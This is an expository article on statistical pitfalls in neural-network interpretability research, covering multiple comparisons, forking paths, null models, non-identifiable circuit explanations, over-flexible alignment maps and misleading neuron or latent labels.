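# Forking paths and multiple comparisons in searching for structure inside trained networks

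## How a search inside a network can produce findings by chance

Interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to explain what goes on inside a trained neural network. Such a network is a very large formula with millions or billions of numerical weights, which a training process adjusts gradually until the outputs fit the training data. No programmer writes the rules that the trained network follows, so researchers have to work backwards from the numbers to find which parts respond to what and how those parts combine. They do this partly out of curiosity and partly to find faults in a system before it does harm.

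Suppose a researcher wants to find the part of a language model that registers whether a film review is favourable. There are thousands of places to look, and she will normally check many of them before writing anything down. Some will match the reviews by luck, much as someone in a large enough crowd will call ten coin tosses correctly. Each possible finding in such a search is a *candidate*, and statisticians call testing many candidates, so that some pass a threshold by chance, *multiple comparisons*. Other sciences met the problem earlier. In a famous 2009 example from brain imaging, a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent responses to photographs of people. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on this example to define a *dead salmon result* as an explanation that a full analysis returns for a system known to lack the mechanism described.

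### What researchers look for, and with what tools

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A neuron is one slot in the list. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look at directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, usually as a direction.

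One way to look for a feature is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a property of the input from the network's activations. The researcher labels some sentences, records the activations at a chosen layer, fits the probe on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. Good accuracy means that the property can be recovered from that layer, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the property in later computation.

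Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't need a property to look for. This second, much simpler network takes an activation vector x, computes a longer list f = σ(Wx + b), and then rebuilds the original as x̂ = Df + c. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero, so each activation vector is rebuilt as a sum of a few directions (columns of D) from a large learned set. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, calls the learned units *latents* to distinguish them from the features they may or may not correspond to. The SAE doesn't label its latents, so somebody has to read the texts on which a latent is most active and decide what they have in common, and a lot of informal searching happens at that step.

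Both methods describe what the activations contain. To find out what a component does, researchers use *ablation*, which means removing the component's activation, or replacing it with another value, and seeing how the output changes. Ablation is also the usual way to find a *circuit*, a part of the network's computation graph that supposedly produces a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Its edges are the connections between components. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. In one standard task, the model is given a text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, and it should continue with "Juana". To cut an edge, the researcher gives the receiving component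 the value that the edge would have carried on a corrupted sentence, in which a name has been swapped. If she cuts every edge outside the circuit and the model still answers much as before, the circuit has high *faithfulness*.

Some researchers look instead for a *partition*, a division of the neurons into groups that might act as modules.

The number of candidates is large even in small models. Pythia-70m has only 70 million parameters, but the public SAE that *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) applied to it has 32,768 latents for a single layer, where the activation vector has 512 dimensions. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 425,984 latents over 26 layers. The same model has 239,616 MLP neurons, but only 234 components if each attention head and each MLP block counts as one. The size of the search therefore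 depends a good deal on the unit the researcher chooses.

A search for circuits has even more candidates, because a circuit can be any subset of a network's edges. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) represents GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a graph with 32,491 edges. Each edge can be included or left out, so there are 2 to the power 32,491 possible subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. The edge count also depends on how edges are defined. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats the same connection at different token positions as different edges and counts about 593,000 for the same network on one task. The number of ways to divide neurons into groups also grows quickly, from 115,975 for ten neurons to about 52 trillion for twenty.

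No algorithm tries every possible set of edges. Some remove edges one at a time and keep the removals that do little damage; others estimate scores for all edges at once and keep the highest-scoring ones. Either way, the reported circuit has been selected from a very large number of candidates. Bhaskar and colleagues noted that earlier papers had also tested the selected circuit on the same prompts used to find it.

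### Null models and p-values

The strength of a finding as evidence depends on what the same search turns up when there is nothing to find. Researchers can check this by applying the same method to a *null model*, a system or dataset built to lack the structure in question. Null models are easy to make in interpretability because a network, unlike a brain, is easy to scramble. Researchers can keep the architecture and draw the weights at random, shuffle the labels on the sentences, or rotate the activations by a random amount. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe scores when the property has no connection with the text. Using random weights shows how well it scores on a network that has learned nothing, and that score can be surprisingly high.

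The *p-value* is the probability of a score at least as high as the observed one, given that the null model is true. (It is not the probability that the finding is false, a misreading that no amount of warning seems to cure.) For most interpretability scores nobody has a formula for this probability, so researchers estimate it by simulation. They run the whole method on B null models and compute

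p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The two ones in (b + 1)/(B + 1) follow from a short argument, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) sets out for geneticists. If the null model is true, the observed score is one more draw from the same source as the B null scores, so it is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks when all the scores are ordered together. The chance that at most b null scores match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(B + 1).

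With B null networks, p can therefore never fall below 1/(B + 1). The smallest possible p is 0.048 with twenty null networks and 0.0099 with a hundred. Twenty are enough to test a single finding, chosen in advance, at the conventional threshold of 0.05, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* emphasizes how little computation this takes.

The floor on the p-value starts to matter when there are many candidates. Researchers who compute b/B instead of (b+1)/(B+1) can get a p-value of exactly zero, which no later correction can raise by multiplying it. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, where about 30 genes will have a p-value of zero even if no gene has any effect. Similarly, in an SAE with 32,768 latents and 1,000 null draws per latent, about 33 latents would get the lowest possible p-value by chance. The crudest correction, Bonferroni,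 divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a researcher would need more than 655,000 draws per latent to get any p-value below 0.05/32,768.

### The arithmetic of chance

Suppose that none of the 32,768 latents has anything to do with the sentiment of a review, and that a researcher tests each one at a significance level of 0.05. Each test still has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, so she can expect about 1,638 false positives.

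Even a search of only twenty independent tests, each with a 0.05 chance of a false positive, has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64, of producing at least one. Statisticians call this probability the *family-wise error rate*. Geneticists favour a more forgiving standard, the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. The expected count of 1,638 holds even if the latents are correlated, but the figure of 0.64 requires independence, because tests that overlap behave like a smaller number of separate ones.

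Usually, though, a researcher reports the best candidate she found, so it is more useful to know how good the best of M worthless candidates will look. If the null scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest lies roughly √(2 ln M) standard deviations above the mean. For M = 32,768 that is 4.56. Suppose the score is the correlation between a latent's activation and the sentiment label over 300 sentences. If the two are unrelated, the correlation is approximately normal around zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058. The formula then puts the best of 32,768 unrelated latents at about 0.26, though it overshoots a little at this size and a typical maximum would be nearer 0.24. A correlation of 0.26 would be strong evidence for a latent the researcher had picked beforehand, with a p-value of about five in a million, but it is close to what noise alone would produce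 in the best latent from this search.

Because the square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, searching more latents raises the figure only slightly. Going from one layer of Pythia-70m to all 425,984 latents of Gemma-2-2B raises it from 0.26 to 0.29. Going from 300 sentences to 1,200 halves it. A researcher who wants to reduce chance findings of this kind therefore does better to collect more text than to search fewer latents.

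The normal approximation may be unreliable here because SAE latents are inactive on most sentences. If a property holds in 3 of the 300 sentences and a latent fires on only one sentence, there is a 1 in 100 chance that this sentence is among the three, which would give a correlation of 0.58. A dictionary with a few thousand such latents would contain dozens of these coincidences. The formula also doesn't apply to circuits. The 2 to the power 32,491 subgraphs share most of their edges, so they are far from independent, and it is hard to say how many separate chances the search has.

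*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives BERT, a small language model from 2018, random weights and runs 300 sentences from film reviews through it. It then reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variation and correlates every direction with the sentiment label. Some directions passed p < 0.05, even though the network was untrained. The paper calls this the easy case, since any standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove such weak correlations. Chance correlations also shrink as the data grow. More data will not help where a random network does carry the information being probed for, or where several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well (*non-identifiability*). Any of these problems can produce an *interpretability illusion*, an explanation that looks valid but does not reflect what the network computes.

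### Forking paths

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can have a multiple comparisons problem even if she runs only one test. Their examples come from psychology. They objected that the usual terms for the problem, "fishing" and "p-hacking", suggest someone running test after test until one gives a significant result, so researchers who know they didn't do this conclude that they don't have the problem.

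Gelman and Loken distinguish fishing, where a researcher performs many tests and reports the best, from a less visible practice, where she performs a single test but settles its details after seeing the data. Different data would have led her to a different and equally reasonable test. This practice falls between fishing and preregistration, where she commits to one test before seeing the data. Gelman and Loken write such a test as T(y; φ(y)), where y is the data and φ stands for the analysis choices, or *forking paths*, which depend on y.

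Their illustration is a study of the theory that context matters, which compares how Democrats and Republicans do on a short mathematics test framed in terms of either health care or the military. An effect found only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, and so would an effect found only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. Each pattern has a 5% chance of appearing when there is no real effect, so the researcher would find support for the theory nearly 10% of the time, even though she can truthfully say that she tested only the pattern she saw. The paper lists several more patterns that would have supported the theory equally well.

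Gelman and Loken argue that it is fair to criticise researchers for analyses they never ran, because the p-value depends on those analyses. A p-value is a claim about how often a procedure would give a result at least as extreme over repeated datasets with no real effect, and the procedure includes whatever the researcher would have done with the other datasets. Michael Wiebe, an economics student whose letter opens *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, thought that the mathematics example sounded like ordinary multiple testing, in which a researcher runs many regressions and reports the significant ones. The arithmetic is similar, but ordinary multiple testing leaves a list of tests that somebody can count and correct for, and no such list exists for analyses that were never run.

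Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulation to measure how much a few small choices by researchers can raise the rate of false positives. They drew 15,000 samples of random numbers with no effect in them and counted how often at least one of several ordinary analyses gave p < 0.05. Having two outcome measures to choose from, or their average, raised the rate from 5% to 9.5%. Collecting ten more observations per group when the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%, optional use of gender as a control to 11.7%, and freedom to drop one of three experimental conditions to 12.6%. A researcher with all four options would get a false positive 60.7% of the time.

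Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the students who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger than the others, with p = 0.040. The effect disappeared without an adjustment for the age of each student's father. Simmons and colleagues wanted researchers to list every variable and condition, and to give the result with and without each exclusion and control, but not to give up all freedom in their choices.

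An interpretability study has forks of its own:

- **Prompts.** Bhaskar and colleagues ran the mango task with one sentence template and again with thirty.
- **Layer.** A feature may show up clearly in one layer and hardly at all in the next, and there are often several SAEs to choose from for the same layer.
- **Metric.** A circuit's faithfulness can mean that its whole output distribution matches the network's, or only that it prefers the right name to the wrong one by a similar margin.
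- **Threshold.** Somebody has to decide how small an effect must be before an edge goes, or how many edges to keep.
- **Examples shown.** A latent usually looks tidier on the texts that activate it most than on those that activate it moderately.

Four sets of prompts, twelve layers, two metrics and three thresholds give a researcher 288 ways to analyse one question, even before she chooses an illustration. She can have a good reason for every choice, but she may think of it only after seeing which option gives the clearer picture. This flexibility can also distort findings in the many interpretability papers that contain no p-values, where the distortion is harder to see.

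If the forks are known, a researcher can treat them as a set of tests. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues, 2024) does this for a hospital study of oxygen levels during brain surgery, where five decisions about missing values, modelling and coding led to 48 versions of the analysis. The method shuffles the outcomes among the patients, runs all 48 versions on the shuffled data and keeps the smallest p-value, then repeats this many times. The adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at least as small as the real study's. The paper illustrates this with an older, disputed claim that women who eat breakfast cereal before pregnancy have more sons. The published p-value was 0.0034, but the original team had also looked at many other foods. When critics shuffled the sexes of the babies and repeated the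 whole search, some food had a p-value at least that small about 28% of the time, so the adjusted p-value was about 0.28. The same method should work for latents or layers if each run on shuffled data repeats the entire search and not just its last step, but it can't correct for forks that nobody recorded.

### Selected circuits in *Zoom In*

A dispute over *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), one of the field's founding papers, raises most of these worries. *Zoom In* proposed that neural networks contain meaningful features, that weights connect these features into meaningful circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across networks. Olah and colleagues worked mainly with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Their best-known example was a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a different orientation.

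Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, objected to how Olah and colleagues had chosen their examples. A network's many neurons and weights form an immense number of subnetworks, and some will look as if they were wired for a purpose. Casper said that Olah and colleagues had picked out a few, made no correction for the many hypotheses they could have tested, and told a story about how each one worked. He thought the stories were good hypotheses, but that this was not an acceptable standard of evidence for work that people justify by its value for safety. He also pointed out that just deleting the weights that don't help can make a network perform a task, so finding a subnetwork that performs it is not much of an achievement.

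This seems a fair description of how the essay's examples were chosen. Olah and colleagues did not draw them at random, and the essay gives no count of the circuits they examined and passed over. How much this matters depends on what happened after the selection. Picking a neuron because the images that excite it most look like curves inflates the evidence from those images, but not the result of a different test on new images. Olah and colleagues ran several such tests on the curve detectors. They generated images to excite each neuron as strongly as possible and got curves. They drew artificial curves, and the neurons responded at the expected orientation and only weakly to straight lines. When they rotated a photograph that excited one curve neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond, which a chance resemblance to curves would give no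 reason to expect.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, examined how neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves over a range of orientations and radii, and reported curve neurons in every vision model they had explored in detail. Selection within InceptionV1 cannot easily explain why curve neurons also appear in other networks. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, read an algorithm for detecting curves off the weights and used it to build an artificial network that does the same job. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a tool the original team did not have, to InceptionV1 and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known orientations.

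These lines of evidence are not fully independent, since largely the same people gathered most of them on the same few neurons. Still, it is very hard to see how luck could produce them all, and Casper described the detailed work on curves as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. His charge still applies to the rest of the essay. The other circuits, such as one that combines detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels into a car detector, had much less evidence behind them, and curves are among the simplest things a vision model could detect. Treating the curve detectors as evidence for the other circuits would be the mistake that Casper had in mind.

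A more general defence is that *Zoom In* was exploratory. Researchers have to think of a hypothesis before they can test it, and they do that by looking around without a plan. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* insists on null models but exempts exploratory work from its framework. Gelman and Loken had some sympathy for researchers who say they simply report what they found, as long as they give up the p-value that goes with a planned test. Casper agreed that the field needs exploration and asked researchers to say when they are doing it.

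In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied the wording of prompts rather than the insides of networks, but they faced the same problem of multiple comparisons. They tested 60 combinations of prompt feature and task. Eleven were significant at the 0.05 level, when about three would be expected by chance. Two remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate. Gong and Wen reported those two as confirmed and listed their uncorrected patterns separately, as suggestions for others to test.

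## Theory on why several explanations can fit one network

Larger samples and corrections for multiple comparisons guard against chance findings, but they don't help when the problem comes from the question a researcher asked or from the network itself.

### Four ways for a finding to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts failures into four kinds. *Estimation error* covers errors that vary with the particular data, random seed or settings, including uncorrected multiple comparisons such as the 1,638 latents that pass a test by chance. *Misspecification* means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a researcher looks for a single direction but the network represents the property along a curve. *Non-identifiability* means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth kind is a mismatch between what a researcher measured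 and what she claims, as when she offers a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes the property.

An experiment by Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows how such a mismatch can arise even with an intervention. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons with large effects on the answer. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the selected neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Their activations are nearly the same for every question, so they can't carry much information about any particular capital. The 27% drop is a real effect that no statistical correction should remove, but it would be a mistake to conclude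 from it that the neurons store facts about capitals.

A multiple-comparisons correction therefore addresses only the part of estimation error that comes from testing many candidates. Comparison with null models addresses much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. Misspecification shows up as a poor fit, provided that somebody reports the fit. Non-identifiability is harder to handle because there is no visible sign of a problem. A correction sets a stricter threshold for accepting an explanation, but it can't separate two explanations that fit equally well, because both will meet the same thresholds.

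### When a question has one answer

*Dead Salmons* describes an *interpretability task* by three choices. The researcher chooses a set of queries, with weights μ for how much each one counts. A query is any question about the network with a definite answer, such as what it outputs when a certain neuron is forced to zero. She also chooses a class of admissible explanations, which might be all circuits or all linear probes, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The error of an explanation e is then

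L(e) = average over queries q, weighted by μ, of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q)

The task is *identifiable* if exactly one explanation has the lowest possible error L, apart from differences the researcher agreed in advance to ignore, such as a rotation of the coordinates. L is the error she would measure with unlimited data, so a larger sample can't make a task identifiable. If several explanations tie, the proper result is the whole set, but a search usually returns only one member, which may change with the random seed or batch of prompts.

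Several explanations can fit one network equally well for two main reasons. *Underspecification* means that the evidence is too limited to choose among the explanations allowed, as when many different probes predict the same labels equally well. It mostly affects methods that make predictions from activations, including probes and SAEs, and the main remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. *Overdetermination* means that the network itself contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. It mostly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and researchers need more varied interventions to deal with it.

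### A network with two sufficient pathways

*Dead Salmons* gives a small example of overdetermination. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to ensure this.

Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit. The four candidates are A alone, B alone, both nodes, and neither. She tests each in the standard way, by setting every node outside the circuit to zero and checking whether the output stays the same. If she keeps only A, then B is 0 and Y equals A, which equals X, so the output is right for both inputs. Keeping only B also works, and keeping both nodes changes nothing. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when X is 1. The other three all have an error of exactly zero, and she can't collect more data to choose between them because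 she has already tried both possible inputs.

The usual way to break a tie is to choose the smallest circuit. This rules out the circuit with both nodes, but the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are the same size. No other rule can choose between them except arbitrarily, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

Now suppose she forces one node to a value while the rest of the network runs normally. With X at 0, she sets A to 1, and the network outputs 1. If the circuit containing only B were correct, A would play no part and the output would still be 0, so this result refutes that circuit. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the circuit containing only A in the same way.

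| Circuit | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A set to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both inputs are equally common and she gives equal weight to five queries (the ordinary run, and each node set to 0 or to 1), each one-node circuit has an error of 0.2 and the two-node circuit has an error of zero. The task is now identifiable, and its answer is the two-node circuit, which the preference for small circuits had ruled out.

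Setting A to 1 gives it the value it would have had if X were 1. Copying a component's activation from a run on a different input in this way is an *interchange intervention*, which researchers already use widely. As long as some explanation fits perfectly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, so dropping queries cannot make an unidentifiable task identifiable. In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, because a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts.

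### Small networks searched exhaustively

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for cases where several explanations fit one network equally well, using networks small enough to test nearly every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

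They searched in two ways, each modelled on a common research strategy. In "where-then-what", they listed every circuit that computes XOR perfectly by itself, then looked for all the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. In "what-then-where", they began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that could compute its intermediate steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions and counted it only if its *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, was 100%.

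Starting from circuits, they found 85 perfect ones with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 explanations of one tiny network. They also worked in the other direction, starting from algorithms, and tried only two. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and requires both to be true. The other checks for A without B and for B without A, and accepts either. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in it.

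As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts from algorithms. None of the trained networks had exactly one circuit explanation.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings, and several differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of inputs that never occurs. One neuron, for example, receives the values of "not both" and "neither", and can be read as either an OR gate or a gate that copies "not both". Their outputs would differ only if "neither" were true and "not both" were false, which is impossible. Merging the readings that give every neuron the same value on every possible input reduces the 24 to six.

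The remaining six arise because a neuron can have three levels of activation. One neuron in the circuit is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1 and least active when both are. A researcher who puts the threshold between the lower two levels gets "not both", and one who puts it between the upper two gets "neither". Both descriptions are accurate, and they conflict only because the search allows only gates with two values. But the same network also has two neurons that can each serve as the "A or B" step of an algorithm. This is much like the two-pathway example, and here it arose through ordinary training.

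Encouragingly, networks trained to compute more gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models do many tasks at once but are also far larger, and it is unclear whether the number of tasks or the size would matter more. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues could search only the last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

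They also found multiple explanations for untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a logic gate. The comparison with the dead salmon is imperfect, since these networks do compute the gate. But the result means that a perfect score is not evidence that training built the mechanism described.

There is some evidence of ties in real language models. Yavuz tested three models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on questions that take two steps to answer. In one question, about *The Lion King*, the intermediate step was Simba and the answer was Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have on the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate step to the right answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron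 in common were each enough to change the preference.

The effects of the neurons roughly add up, so any few with strong enough effects will determine the answer. Non-overlapping subsets were also more common where the model had been less sure of its answer. It is therefore hard to justify calling these subsets rival mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) similarly reports that whole circuits with different structures carried out identical functions in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

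### Matching any network to any algorithm

In their searches, Méloux and colleagues required each step of an algorithm to correspond to particular neurons. Researchers often allow more freedom by using an *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They match a step of the algorithm with some of these coordinates. To test the match, they swap those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the network finish. They usually find the map by training it until the swaps have the effect the algorithm predicts, a method called distributed alignment search. Most researchers require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens without that requirement in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

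They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
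- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions are the strongest. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation that differs for every input identifies the input. After a swap, the new coordinates are normally a combination that no real input produces. An unrestricted map can convert that combination back into any activation, including one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

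The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so they also trained some. With a flexible non-linear map, a small untrained network agreed with an algorithm on over 80% of interventions in a yes-or-no task. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task in which Kristi gives somebody a mango, using an algorithm whose only intermediate step records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, randomly initialised models of every size matched this algorithm almost perfectly, although only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters ever learn the task. The theorem's last assumption evidently isn't needed in practice. Linear maps gave more sensible results, since their accuracy in the largest model rose roughly in line with the model's own ability during training.

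The non-linear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from the maps' training data. Testing on more sentences with the same names would not have exposed this weakness. A researcher can therefore catch some of these false matches by changing the kind of test data rather than the amount.

### Realism, simplicity and narrower maps

A realist holds that a network runs one particular algorithm, whether or not current tests can identify it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) provide the theory for this view with a general account of when an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network. *Dead Salmons* leaves room for realism but points out that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because they want the evidence to single out the true algorithm. Realists also have to say which alignment maps count. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational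 Explanation* (2025) accepts that, under minimal conditions, every network implements every algorithm if the map is unconstrained. It compares this problem to older "triviality" arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough.

Realism may be easier to defend about the algorithm than about its location. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not settle where the network represents each variable. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest looking for whatever stays the same when the components change, because an explanation can be stable at a higher level and unstable in its details. This suggestion fits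 the Pythia circuits, which had different structures but the same function, but not the XOR network, which matched two different algorithms.

When theories fit equally well, scientists in other fields often choose the simplest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends doing the same in interpretability, and also preferring explanations that are fruitful and "hard to vary", meaning that their details can't be changed without spoiling them. These preferences should help with underspecification, because an unrestricted alignment map is about as easy to vary as an explanation can be. They help much less with overdetermination. In the two-pathway network, for example, the smallest circuits were both wrong about the effect of forcing a node. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubted that one extra node was a good reason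 to reject an entirely different explanation.

The most practical reply is to limit the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features linearly. They admit they can't formally justify their preference for linear maps, and other researchers have found features that don't seem to be stored linearly.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) argues that even linear maps can make a model appear to follow a rule it doesn't use. Suppose that one direction in a layer separates sentences with male subjects from sentences with female ones, and that another direction pushes the model towards singular or plural verbs. A linear map can tie the two together, so that swapping a coordinate between sentences changes the verb according to the subject's gender, even if the model never uses gender to choose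 a verb. The paper proves that such a map exists whenever the two directions separate their cases cleanly enough, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1b, a model with a billion parameters, a trained map produced this rule, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are".

The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. According to a hypothesis from a benchmark, it uses a variable for carrying the one. The team found a map that appeared to control this variable, so that switching off the carry in 27 + 64 should give 81 instead of 91. When they deleted the two directions that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after they deleted random pairs. They acknowledge that the model may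 have compensated for the loss, but the directions do not seem to matter much for addition. A further check supported this. The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output in both the gender and carry cases, but the two could line up for genuine subject-verb agreement.

Restricting the map further helped in these experiments. Both false matches used a rotation followed by a small linear adjustment to two coordinates, and rotations alone could not reproduce them reliably. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) considers other restrictions, such as giving each variable its own separate part of the system and intervening on several variables at once, and concludes that they reduce the problem without eliminating it. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*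 proposes taking the restrictions from linguistic theory. That would rule out the gender rule, since no account of English grammar allows it. A similar use of theory would not have ruled out the carry, because most people learn to add by carrying.

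## Constructed cases where a convincing explanation is wrong

Individual counterexamples show that a researcher using ordinary methods on an ordinary model can run into a false match, which a proof that false matches exist does not show. In the best-known counterexamples, from 2021 and 2023, the error arises when the researcher selects which sentences to read, which direction to intervene on, or which inputs to test.

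### Reading only the top ten sentences

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined whether single neurons in BERT's last layer have a clear meaning. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most strongly. In a dataset of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what a particular song meant. A researcher with only this dataset could reasonably have reported a neuron for song titles. In Wikipedia passages, however, the same neuron responded most to sentences that open with a date, and in novels, to sentences about someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

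The team tested how general this was on four datasets with 624,712 sentences in all: the Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia and the novels. Annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded any property that at least three of the sentences shared. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction or ten chosen at random.

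Two annotators read each set. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons and in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions. Both found one in only 4 of the 29 random sets, so they were not simply seeing patterns in everything. Top-ten lists evidently look meaningful for almost any direction, including ones that nobody has a reason to think BERT uses. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and the average neuron had 2.5 different ones across the four datasets.

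Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each dataset occupies its own region, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the datasets apart. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and therefore share a topic. The annotators also contributed, since some were much more inclined than others to see a pattern.

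The neurons did carry some meaning. For about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four datasets, far more often than expected by chance. Reading ten sentences out of 164,246 Quora questions is a poor way to find such a trend. The top ten are also an odd sample, since the 1% of questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, although the illusion persisted when the team left these questions out.

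People who label SAE latents have the same problem on a larger scale. *DECODE* (2026) points out that an SAE has too many latents for anyone to inspect by hand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes Anthropic's automated method. One language model writes a description of each latent, a model predicts the latent's activations from that description, and the correlation between the predicted and real activations is the latent's interpretability score.

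A stricter test is to write new text from the description and see whether the latent responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases where the latent did not respond. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, described one as responding to instructions for web development, but texts written to fit that description produced no activation. The latent actually responded to the programming language Dart. The other latent's description was "third-person singular verbs", but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. A reader would accept either description after a glance at the examples. However, the paper uses these cases to promote a new labelling method, so they are weak evidence of how many labels in the catalogue are wrong.

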